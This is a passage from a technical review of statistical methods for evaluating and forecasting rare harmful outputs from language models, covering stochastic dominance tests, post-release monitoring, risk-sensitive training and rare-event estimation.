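If the only possible losses are 0, 10 and 100, the evaluator needs to compare the models only at cut-offs of 0 and 10, because the average excess over a cut-off changes linearly between possible losses. At 0, the average excess is the mean loss, which is 0.95 for A and 1.2 for Z. At 10, it is 0.45 for A and 0.9 for Z. By the usual normal approximation, A needs roughly 15,000 uses of each model to have an 80% chance of passing both comparisons, while the second comparison alone would need about 3,700.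 A is safer than Z for every risk-averse evaluator, but the test may need a lot of data to show it.

### Dominance over a restricted range

That calculation depends on knowing that no loss can exceed 100. If losses of 1,000 are possible, the evaluator must also compare the average amount by which losses exceed 100. This average is 0 in both samples, and the evaluator cannot show that A's true average is lower than Z's from samples with no losses above 100, however large they are.

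Davidson and Duclos show that the problem is general when losses vary continuously in the tail. They work with incomes, where the low end is the bad one, but their argument carries over to losses. Suppose that the largest loss in either sample comes from Z. Just below that loss, one of Z's n uses is above the cut-off and none of A's is. The test statistic for first-order dominance at that point is

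t = √(n / (n − 1))

which is barely more than 1 for any reasonable sample size. Significance at the 5% level requires about 1.64, so the test can never establish dominance over the whole range. A follow-up paper, *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance: Some Further Results*, repeats this conclusion and extends the approach to higher orders. The barrier disappears if enough uses fall exactly on the worst possible loss, as they may on a scale with a top grade.

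Davidson and Duclos therefore recommend testing dominance over a restricted range. The evaluator can fix the range in advance or report the widest range over which the test finds dominance, much like a confidence limit. In their simulations, the test at a nominal 5% level wrongly found dominance in only 2.1% of cases with samples of 128 and 91, and in 4.4% with samples of 4,096 and 3,067. Resampling methods brought the error rates closer to 5%.

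Leaving out the extreme end can be dangerous when measuring harm. If the test stops at losses of 100, B dominates Z even in first order, just as it did on the five-grade harm scale. Davidson and Duclos defend such restrictions for incomes on the ethical ground that everyone below some survival level is so badly off that their exact income may not matter. For harm, this would mean treating losses of 100 and 1,000 as equally bad, which is hard to accept if the second involves ten times as many deaths. A restricted test therefore needs separate evidence about losses beyond its range, for example from a model fitted to the extreme tail.

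Perhaps because of these difficulties, tests that presume non-dominance are much less common. The review *ODC and ROC curves, comparison curves, and stochastic dominance* (2024) calls the problem "highly non-standard" and lists only a few solutions, most of which restrict the range, relax the definition of dominance or assume a particular shape.

### Monitoring after release

Presuming dominance makes more sense once a model is in use, because the evaluator has already accepted it and wants to know when to withdraw it. But running a conventional test every day raises the overall risk of a false alarm, because each test could produce one by chance.

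*Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a test that an evaluator can check at any time. The test works like a series of bets against dominance, starting with 1 dollar. Each round compares one loss from the new model with one from the benchmark. With a cut-off of 100, for example, the evaluator stakes some of the money on the new model's loss being above 100 and the benchmark's loss not being above it. If this happens, the stake doubles. If the opposite happens, the stake is lost, and otherwise nothing changes. If the new model dominates, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the initial dollar ever grows to 20 dollars is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore reject dominance as soon as the money reaches 20 dollars.

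If the evaluator bet everything at the cut-off of 100, five disasters from B and none from Z would turn 1 dollar into 32. The real method takes longer because it has to find out where the violations are. It spreads the money over many cut-offs and sets each stake from past results. At each cut-off, the stake that makes the money grow fastest is

λ = (p − q) / (p + q)

where p is the probability of winning a round and q the probability of losing it.

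In simulations with continuous monitoring, the false-alarm rates of three conventional tests soon passed 5% and kept rising, while the betting test's rate stayed below 5%. The first-order version makes no assumption about the shape of the loss distribution, so it can handle many zeros and harm scales with only a few grades. It does assume that successive pairs of losses are independent and come from the same distribution, which is doubtful when users' queries change. Arnold and colleagues also extend the method to second-order dominance. For losses, this extension is guaranteed to eventually detect a violation only if the loss has an upper limit.

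### Almost dominance for language models

Nitsure and colleagues handle the problem of testing every level differently, by tolerating some violation of dominance. Researchers had already used a tolerant form of first-order dominance to compare neural networks. Nitsure and colleagues developed a second-order version and applied it to language models.

Their method compares integrated quantiles, which, in terms of losses, are the running totals used earlier to compare A with Z. For the worst share t of uses, the total is

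T_X(t) = ∫_{1−t}^1 VaR_q(X) dq = t · ES_{1−t}(X)

To measure how far X falls short of dominating Y, they square the difference between the totals and calculate how much of it comes from places where X is worse:

violation ratio = ∫_0^1 (max{T_X(t) − T_Y(t), 0})² dt / ∫_0^1 (T_X(t) − T_Y(t))² dt

The ratio is 0 if X dominates Y and 1 if Y dominates X. Swapping the models turns a ratio of 0.2 into 0.8. X almost dominates Y if the ratio is at most a chosen threshold ε, which has to be below 0.5.

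A single threshold may not give a consistent order for a dozen models, so Nitsure and colleagues also propose a relative test that doesn't need a threshold. They average each model's violation ratios against all the others and rank the models from the lowest average to the highest. With only two models, this is the same as setting the threshold ε to 0.5.

To allow for sampling error, the paper proves a central limit theorem showing that, in large samples, the error in the estimated ratio is approximately normal and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It estimates the size of this error with 1,000 bootstrap samples. The null hypothesis is that the ratio exceeds ε, so the burden of proof is on the claim that a model is better, but the test requires evidence only of almost dominance.

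Testing every pair of models creates many chances for a false result. The algorithm therefore divides the significance level by the square of the number of models. For 12 models, it divides 0.05 by 144, so a difference must be about 3.4 standard errors from the threshold, instead of 1.6, to be significant. Each model's final rank depends on how many of these tests it wins.

The published algorithm divides the bootstrap standard deviation by √n, which appears to be an error because that standard deviation already shrinks as the sample grows. With 5,000 observations, this would make the margin of error about 70 times too small. The code used for the experiments may not have the same problem.

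### Two experiments

The first experiment compared 12 models on 5,000 items from Mix-Instruct, a dataset for testing how well models follow instructions. Eight automatic metrics scored each answer. Nitsure and colleagues replaced each score with its percentile among all models' answers and combined the eight percentiles into one number.

They then compared their ranking with one based on mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats others. Open Assistant came first on both. The rankings differed most on Flan-T5, which was 6th by mean win rate but last by relative second-order dominance. StableLM fell from 8th to 11th, while ChatGLM rose from 4th to 2nd. A ranking based on ChatGPT's judgements put Flan-T5 11th, which supports the lower position. But that ranking also used relative dominance, so some of the agreement may come from the shared method. First-order dominance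 also put Flan-T5 11th, so the disagreement with mean win rate doesn't depend on second-order dominance.

The rankings were the same at thresholds of ε = 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4, except that two neighbouring models swapped places. This suggests the method is stable on this dataset, though the metrics measured the quality of answers, not harm.

The second experiment was more relevant to safety. Five models each wrote ten completions for each of about 10,000 toxic prompts and 10,000 harmless ones, and Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored the text on six measures. Across all prompts, MPT-30B ranked safest and Llama 2 70B least safe. First- and second-order dominance gave the same order.

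The ranking depended heavily on the classifier's input. On toxic prompts, Llama 2 70B ranked 4th when the classifier received only the completion and 1st when it also received the prompt.

Falcon 40B's results are odder. It came last on both the toxic prompts and the harmless ones, however the researchers scored the text. On the two sets combined, it came 4th when the classifier saw only the completions and 2nd when it also saw the prompts. Any model that dominated Falcon in first order on both sets would also dominate it on the combination. So either some of these rankings reflect something much weaker than dominance, or the published table contains a mistake.

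The margins of error are also doubtful because the published algorithm resamples the scores as if the ten completions of each prompt were independent.

### How a severe tail passes

A good reason to use almost dominance is that it accepts models like C, which strict dominance rejects only because of a loss of 101 once in a billion uses. C's violation ratio against Z is practically 0. But the same tolerance can also accept B.

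B's ratio against Z depends on the difference between their running totals of loss, counted from the worst uses to the harmless ones. Over the worst thousandth, B's loss is 1,000 and Z's is 100, so B's total becomes larger by 0.001 × 900 = 0.9. Z then has losses of 100 where B has losses of 10, so the gap narrows, reaching 0 at the worst 2% of uses. B's total ends up 0.1 lower than Z's, which is the difference between their means. When the difference changes linearly from a to b over a width h, the integral of its square is h(a² + ab + b²)/3.

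| Worst share t | B's total minus Z's | Integral of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.001 | rises from 0 to 0.9 | 0.000270 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | falls from 0.9 to 0.09 | 0.002697 |
| 0.01 to 0.011 | stays at 0.09 | 0.000008 |
| 0.011 to 0.02 | falls from 0.09 to 0 | 0.000024 |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | falls from 0 to −0.1 | 0.000033 |
| 0.03 to 1 | stays at −0.1 | 0.009700 |

The first four rows, where B is worse, add up to about 0.0030, and all six add up to about 0.0127. The violation ratio is therefore 0.0030 / 0.0127, or about 0.236. B passes at ε = 0.25, although its worst loss is ten times as large as Z's.

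The last row shows why. B's lower mean gives it an advantage of only 0.1 across 97% of uses, while its disadvantage is up to nine times as large but applies across only 2%. Making the disasters larger and proportionally rarer hardly changes this. If B caused a loss of 10,000 once in ten thousand uses, the ratio would be 0.273, and it would stay below 0.28 for even larger, rarer disasters. B would therefore pass at ε = 0.4 however large the disasters became.

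A stricter threshold helps in B's case, since B fails at 0.08, but it doesn't remove the problem. A model that causes a loss of 1,000 once in 2,000 uses, and is otherwise harmless, has a ratio of about 0.0007 against Z. The ratio is this small because the model's mean loss is less than half of Z's, which far outweighs the difference in the tail.

Nitsure and colleagues include a similar case when they test their method. They simulate two normal distributions, which, converted to losses, have means of 0 and −0.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. The second has a lower mean loss but a much worse tail, with an ES at 0.99 of about 4.8 compared with 2.7 for the first. Its violation ratio is 0.45, and the researchers count the test as successful when it ranks the second distribution as better.

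Relative dominance is more lenient still. Among A, B and Z, the average violation ratios are 0 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.88 for Z, so B ranks above Z, the benchmark. The order can also depend on which unrelated models are included, which shouldn't affect a release decision. Suppose three models with the same losses as D join a comparison of B and Z. Z then ranks ahead of B, because Z dominates all three and B doesn't.

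### Data that are mostly zeros

The central limit theorem assumes that losses are bounded and have a smooth probability density. Its formula for the margin of error divides by that density. Harm losses usually have no such density, because most uses cause exactly zero harm and the rest may fall on a few grades of harm. The theorem doesn't apply to such data, so the test's stated confidence level is unsupported, though the test may still give correct answers.

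In an appendix, Nitsure and colleagues describe a version of the test that may suit harm better, which compares cumulative distributions instead of quantiles. For second-order dominance of losses, it compares the average amount by which each model's losses exceed a cut-off x, counting losses below x as zero, and then calculates the violation ratio across all cut-offs. Nitsure and colleagues prove that the bootstrap estimates the variance correctly in large samples for the first-order version, and state that the second-order proof is similar. The proof requires bounded losses and independent samples, but the losses don't need to have a density.

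Both versions give a ratio of 0 when one model strictly dominates another, but they can differ enormously when it doesn't. B's ratio against Z is 0.236 in the quantile version and about 0.9999 in the version that uses cut-offs from 0 to 1,000. The quantile version weights every use equally, so its result depends mostly on harmless uses. The cut-off version weights every unit on the loss scale equally, and B is worse than Z at almost every cut-off up to 1,000. An evaluator who reports almost dominance therefore has to state which version they used, because a model can meet a threshold under one version and fail the same threshold under the other.

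Converting scores to percentiles, as in the first experiment, makes the problem worse. A loss of 1,000 then counts only as the largest loss in the pool, no matter how far it exceeds the next largest. Converting B's and Z's pooled losses to percentiles lowers B's violation ratio under the quantile version to nearly 0.

The betting test avoids the continuity problem, and so do the bootstrap tests in *Nonparametric Tests for Bivariate Stochastic Dominance without Continuity Assumptions* (2018), which compare two outcomes jointly, such as two types of harm. Both methods take dominance as the null hypothesis, so passing them is weak evidence for a release. For a scale with a few known grades, the strict test with one comparison per cut-off is simpler, and a new model passes it only if there is strong evidence of dominance.

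*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends the language-model method to several metrics at once. It tests almost first-order dominance without first combining the metrics into one number, so it accounts for how they vary together. For safety, it could matter whether a model's dangerous answers are also its most persuasive ones. The test still allows some violation of dominance, so a favourable result again does not establish full dominance.

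### Training with a dominance constraint

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* uses dominance to train a model rather than to evaluate a finished one. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), starts from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The researchers first train it to follow instructions and use this version as the reference. Two other models, trained on human preferences, score each answer for helpfulness and harm, and the harm score serves as the loss.

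During training, the researchers reward helpful answers and apply the constraint described earlier, which adds up only the quantile gaps that favour the new model. They estimate the quantiles from sampled answers and require the sum to be at least 10. To turn this requirement into a training signal, they use a smoothed form of optimal transport, the mathematics of changing one distribution into another with the least total movement.

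They also weight the gaps to emphasise different parts of the distribution. The weights connect the method to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles:

ρ_w(X) = ∫_0^1 w(q) · VaR_q(X) dq

The weights w(q) add up to 1 and never decrease as q rises, so worse losses count at least as much as milder ones. Equal weights give the mean, and spreading all the weight evenly over the levels above p gives ES at p.

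The researchers tried seven weightings of RAD, with three training runs each, and compared them with Safe RLHF, which limits only the mean loss. The harm-scoring model used in training rated 55% of the reference model's answers safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 97% for the version of RAD weighted for ES at 0.9. Equal weights gave 92%, and the version that concentrated on VaR gave 88%, with large differences between its runs.

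The ES version had a better weighted average in the tail than Safe RLHF but a worse mean. Since the mean is ES at p = 0, it didn't dominate Safe RLHF. This trade-off may be acceptable in a medical setting.

The researchers also used HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. This is better evidence because neither the prompts nor the judge was used in training. Five of the seven versions beat Safe RLHF more often than they lost to it. The clearest result came from a version whose weights rise with the square of q, which won 30.4% of comparisons, lost 20.7% and tied the rest. The ES version won 28.6% and lost 24.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Overall, emphasising the tail probably helped slightly.

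The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the word "constraint" suggests. For any weighting, the paper proves that

reduction in spectral risk = weighted gaps where the new model is better − weighted gaps where it is worse

The constraint sets a minimum for the first term but no maximum for the second. If the second term is 0, the new model dominates the reference at every quantile that carries weight, and its spectral risk is lower than the reference's by at least the required amount. If the second term is not 0, the new model's spectral risk can be higher than the reference's.

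This can happen even with weights chosen to protect the tail. Suppose that Z is the reference for B and the weights are those of ES at 0.99. B is better by 90 in nine tenths of the worst 1% of uses, which lowers its ES relative to Z's by 0.9 × 90 = 81. It is worse by 900 in the remaining tenth, which raises its ES by 0.1 × 900 = 90. B's ES at 0.99 is therefore 9 higher than Z's, but a constraint requiring gaps of at least 50 in B's favour would still accept B.

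The paper states that the unfavourable gaps typically approach 0 as training converges. Its comparisons with other models report only the difference between the two sums, so they don't show how often this happens. A limit on the unfavourable gaps would give a firmer guarantee. Requiring second-order dominance would also be enough, because every spectral risk measure is a weighted average of ES at different levels. A model that dominates only in second order, such as A, could still qualify.

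## Rare harms that the sample misses

An estimate from a sample takes no account of losses that the sample doesn't contain. B causes a loss of 1,000 once in a thousand uses, so the chance that 1,000 random uses of B include no such loss is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

The evaluator's conclusion about B depends mostly on how many of these disasters appear in the sample. The table assumes that the sample also contains exactly ten losses of 10.

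| Disasters in the sample | Chance | Estimated mean of B | Estimated ES of B at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.1 | 109 |
| 2 | 18% | 2.1 | 208 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 3.1 or more | 307 or more |

B has a true mean of 1.1 and a true ES of 109 at 0.99, while Z has a mean of 1.2 and an ES of 100. If the sample contains no disasters, B looks far safer than Z. B will almost always appear to dominate Z in first order too, because it has fewer losses of 10 and none of 100.

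About 3,000 uses reduce the chance of missing the disasters to 5%. In general, an evaluator needs about 3/r uses to have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that occurs with probability r per use, so a one-in-a-million harm requires about three million uses. Conversely, if n independent uses contain no disaster, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the disaster rate is below about 3/n.

Even a rate that low can leave room for a lot of harm. If each disaster causes a loss of s, disasters at a rate of 3/n can add up to

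3s / (n · (1 − p))

to ES at level p. With s = 1,000 and 3,000 uses without a disaster, this is 100 at the 0.99 level, as much as Z's entire ES. Reducing it to 10 takes 30,000 uses, or three million if a disaster could cause a loss of 100,000. The sample size therefore depends on how large the unseen losses might be, which the sample can't reveal.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) projects the number of failures after release by multiplying the expected number of queries by the failure rate in tests. This is a reasonable first approximation if queries are independent and the tests contain some failures. But if there are no failures in 1,000 tests, the projection is zero for any number of queries. The true failure rate could still be 3/1,000, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million queries.

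### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures that never occurred in the evaluation. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which can be tiny but is rarely exactly zero, and study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

The method has four steps. The evaluator converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

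ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a higher probability. The evaluator then takes the ten highest scores and estimates the share of queries that reach each one. With 1,000 queries, this share is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth. The third step fits a straight line to these ten points by least squares:

log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

Finally, the evaluator extends the line to the number of queries n expected after release. The score that one query in n should exceed is

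ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and reversing the first formula turns it back into a probability. (The paper prints the opposite sign before b, which appears to be a slip.)

Suppose that among 1,000 queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. For simplicity, the line here passes through only these two points. As queries become ten times rarer, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold step, the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, and the riskiest of a million about 6.5%. The evaluator would forecast a serious problem even though no answer in the test was likely to be harmful.

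The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues use an analogy with how language models improve during training as a reason to expect this for elicitation probabilities, but the main support is that the forecasts often worked.

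The researchers tested misuse with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling answers.

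On average, the forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was wrong by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that percentage and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method usually works fairly well but sometimes fails badly. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude for samples of 100 to 1.3 for samples of 1,000.

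Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The probability that at least one query elicits a harmful output can be high even if no single query is risky. With a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting one, it is 63%. Forecasts from samples of 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

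In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword specific to each substance. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Checking whole answers is a more realistic measure of harm, but the probabilities were much higher and the extrapolation reached at most 10,000 queries, so the result provides little evidence about rare harms.

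### When the riskiest queries are of a different kind

The method assumes that evaluation queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not test what happens when it fails. Even if it holds, the sample may by chance include no queries of the most dangerous kind.

Suppose that every query to B has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a disaster. The elicitation probabilities then reveal the danger even if no disaster occurs in the test. If instead one query in a thousand always produces a disaster and the others never do, 37% of samples of 1,000 queries will contain no dangerous query. In those samples, a line through the ten highest scores describes only safe queries.

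Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecasts can also be too low on real prompts. Using prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, they forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although the later set of prompts was only about eight times as large as the evaluation set.

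Random noise in the highest scores usually makes a forecast based on ten points too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues had more overestimates than underestimates. If the tail isn't straight on the chosen scale, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the sample misses a rare kind of risky query, the forecast is too low. An evaluator can't treat the usual overestimate as a safety margin, because the other errors may be larger.

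If a model's behaviour on common queries carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, a better forecasting formula can't make up for a kind of query that is missing from the sample. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model to make the forecast accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training set has to include the rare kinds of query, though, so the approach is most useful for dangers that the developer already knows about.

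### Sampling from a more harmful version

Other methods hold the query fixed and estimate how often the model answers it harmfully. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful outputs more often. Each answer then receives a weight that corrects for the alteration. For a query c and k sampled answers x₁, …, xₖ, the estimated elicitation probability is

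(1/k) · Σᵢ [p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)] · h(xᵢ)

Here p is the probability of the answer under the original model, q is its probability under the altered version, and h is 1 if a judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 times and the altered version does so once in ten. If the alteration raises the probability of every harmful answer by the same factor, each harmful answer has a weight of 0.001. Among 500 answers from the altered version, about 50 will be harmful, so the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. If the evaluator instead drew 500 answers from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

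The researchers prepare a range of altered versions of the model, use a tenth of the queries to choose the one that should give the most stable estimates, and run it on all the queries. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, and the altered version must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can.

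The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary answers per query, which limits how far anyone can check the method. A harm with a probability of one in 10,000 appears only about once in such a sample. The paper also reports estimates as low as five in a trillion, which the experiment cannot confirm. The judge's false alarms limit the check further, because they can easily outnumber harms this rare.

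Sampling 10,000 ordinary answers per request reversed the order of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and made the other three models look much less safe. The share of harmful requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. These shares count a request that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts the same as one that produces it every time, so they matter most for a user who keeps trying. Calculating ES on ordinary traffic requires the probability of a harmful answer to each request.

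### The same request in other words

An accurate estimate for one query may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording a request often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability rose from 0.0002 for the original wording to 0.45 for the most harmful paraphrase.

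Ordinary sampling confirmed the effect. With 100 answers per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a subset of the original requests, and to 61% when each request was replaced by its most harmful paraphrase. Each of these paraphrases was the worst of 25 versions, so a typical paraphrase makes less difference. Still, an evaluator with a fixed budget who wants to estimate harm in ordinary use should probably test many wordings before refining the estimate for any one.

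The researchers then used 30% of the paraphrases to forecast the highest elicitation probability among the other 70%, with good results. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the forecast chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

This is an easier test than forecasting new kinds of request, because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request on both sides. The formula also gives zero for any τ above the highest value in the evaluation set. Fitting a straight line, as Jones and colleagues do, avoids that limitation but requires assuming a shape for the tail.

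### How importance weights go wrong

Importance sampling is correct on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose there are two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of one in 10,000 under the original model. The altered version produces the first kind once in ten answers and the second once in a million. A sample of 500 answers will almost always contain only the first kind, so the evaluator will estimate about one in 10,000, half the true total, and will have no way to tell from the sample that this is too low. About once in 2,000 samples, an answer of the second kind appears with a weight of 100 and the estimate jumps to about 0.2, which brings the average over all samples up to the true total.

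Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain why this is especially difficult for language models. An answer's weight is the product of the ratios for each word or part of a word, so small differences compound. If the two versions differ by 1% at each of 500 steps, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 145. They also point out that Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful answers to build the altered version, and these may be hard to find when the harm is very rare.

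Their own method needs no such examples. They tested it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, all of which they could check against independent reference values. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates on the small model GPT-2 were typically within a factor of about 16 of the reference value. Each estimate used 128 answers once the altered version was ready. This is much stronger evidence about very rare events than Angell and colleagues have. But many of the events were simple, such as whether particular words appeared, and the larger of the two models had only about 2.6 billion parameters.

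Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, not an altered version, and regularly shift computation towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. The benefit depends on how well the model's internal signals identify those answers.

### Raising the threshold step by step

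A very small probability can also be estimated as the product of several larger ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does this for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling is impractical. If one answer in ten passes some level of severity, one in ten of those passes a higher level, and one in ten of those passes a third, the probability of passing the third level is one in a thousand.

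Eshra and colleagues apply the idea to the prompts in a method called RARETRAP. They generate 1,000 random prompts from a specified distribution, score the severity of each answer and keep the worst 10%. The score that separates these from the rest becomes the first threshold. They then make small random changes to the surviving prompts, in a way that preserves the original probabilities, and accept only new prompts whose answers also pass the threshold. From this new set they again keep the worst 10%, and they continue until the answers reach the target severity. If m is the number of sets, the estimated probability is

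0.1^(m − 1) × (share of the last set that reaches the target)

One test estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, produced at least 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, each reached by about a tenth of the answers in its set, and about a third of the fourth set reached 20,000. The estimated probability was therefore about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or one in 3,000. The test used 3,700 answers, and the same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced only about one answer that long.

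The researchers compared RARETRAP with ordinary sampling in four settings, running it five times in each. In every setting, RARETRAP's average estimate fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. The researchers don't claim that it is accurate for much rarer events, and the smallest probability they report for any of the models is about one in 4,000.

RARETRAP only needs to send prompts and read answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. But its prompts are strings of 40 tokens that a random procedure chooses from another model's vocabulary. They look so unlike normal queries that the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Choosing the tokens with a different model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The results are useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts, but not for estimating how often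 users will encounter the behaviour.

The method is also harder to use on harm than on answer length. Answer length varies from one prompt to the next, so an evaluator can always select a worst 10%. But Z and B are both harmless in at least 97% of uses, so the worst 10% would include many answers with a loss of 0, and the first threshold would be 0. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that tied scores can bias their estimates. An evaluator would need a score that also distinguishes between harmless answers, such as the elicitation probability that Jones and colleagues use.

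### From the chance of harm to its size

Most of these methods estimate the probability that something harmful happens, while ES also depends on how bad it is. Suppose an evaluator knows that B has a disaster in exactly one use in a thousand but doesn't know how large the losses are. If their average is s, B's ES at the 0.99 level is

(0.001 × s + 0.009 × 10) / 0.01 = s/10 + 9

This is 19 if disasters cause an average loss of 100, 109 if the average is 1,000, and 10,009 if it is 100,000. Even if we knew the exact probability of a disaster, we couldn't tell from it which of the three values is correct.

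To calculate ES, the evaluator needs the probability of exceeding every loss x beyond the cut-off:

ES_p(L) = VaR_p(L) + 1/(1 − p) · ∫ P(L > x) dx, from x = VaR_p(L) upwards

RARETRAP comes closest to providing this, because each threshold gives one point on the curve. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the probability of exceeding 1,719 tokens was about 0.01, and for 8,118 tokens it was about 0.001. The experiment cut answers off just above 20,000 tokens. The curve never rises between thresholds, so ES at the 0.99 level must be between about 2,800 and 9,300 tokens, ignoring sampling error. More thresholds would narrow the range. Length doesn't measure harm, but the same calculation would work for a harm score with enough distinct values.

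Importance sampling can also provide the curve. The evaluator records each answer's loss, rather than only whether the answer is harmful, and adds up the weights of all answers with a loss above x. Repeating this for many queries and weighting each query by how common it is gives the loss distribution for ordinary use. However, the altered version has to produce the most severe answers often enough. A version chosen because it produces many mildly harmful answers may almost never produce a catastrophic one, and the estimate of ES will then usually be too low.

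Jones and colleagues' main forecast is less suited to calculating ES. It gives the elicitation probability of the riskiest query among n, which may contribute very little to total harm because few people send it. To calculate ES, an evaluator would need the whole distribution of elicitation probabilities and a severity for each harmful output. The large errors in the forecast probabilities would still carry over to ES.

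### Estimating the shape of the tail

The evaluator could instead fit a curve to the largest losses in the sample and extend it to losses that nobody has seen. The usual choice is the generalised Pareto distribution, which describes how far losses exceed a high threshold u:

P(L − u > y | L > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. If ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit. If ξ is zero, the tail shrinks exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and very large losses remain fairly likely.

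ES is very sensitive to the shape parameter ξ. For ξ below 1, the average excess over the threshold is σ / (1 − ξ), which is about 3σ at ξ = 0.69 and about 34σ at ξ = 0.97. An evaluator who extends the tail this way therefore needs a precise estimate of ξ.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how hard this is to obtain. He scored text from four open models with Detoxify, the toxicity classifier described earlier. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to one model's input seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were almost the same, at 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot had passed a standard test of whether the curve fitted the data, but it was unreliable because each of its estimates relied on only the 100 highest scores.

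Zhou gives a formula for the number of losses above the threshold that each model needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ in shape:

n ≥ 15.7 · (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

For a difference of 0.1 and a shape near 0, this is about 1,570 losses above the threshold, or 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. Four times as many are needed if the shape is near 1, where ES is most sensitive to it.

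Even with the larger sample, the tail fits were unreliable. Detoxify's scores range from 0 to 1, and most of the models' scores were close to 0, with a few near 1. The fitted shape parameters were between 0.9 and 1.2, which suggests extremely heavy tails. But a shape of 1 or more implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that can't exceed 1. For one model, Mistral-Nemo, the estimate also changed from 1.21 with the threshold at the 95th percentile to −1.01 with it at the 99th.

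Zhou then converted each score s to log(s / (1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the curve now fitted all four models, with shapes between about −0.18 and 0. He concludes that the true tails are light. This is right for the converted scores, but neither scale measures harm in the world, so it doesn't settle how heavy the tail of actual harm is. The conversion also isn't convex over the whole range, so it can change which model dominates in second order.

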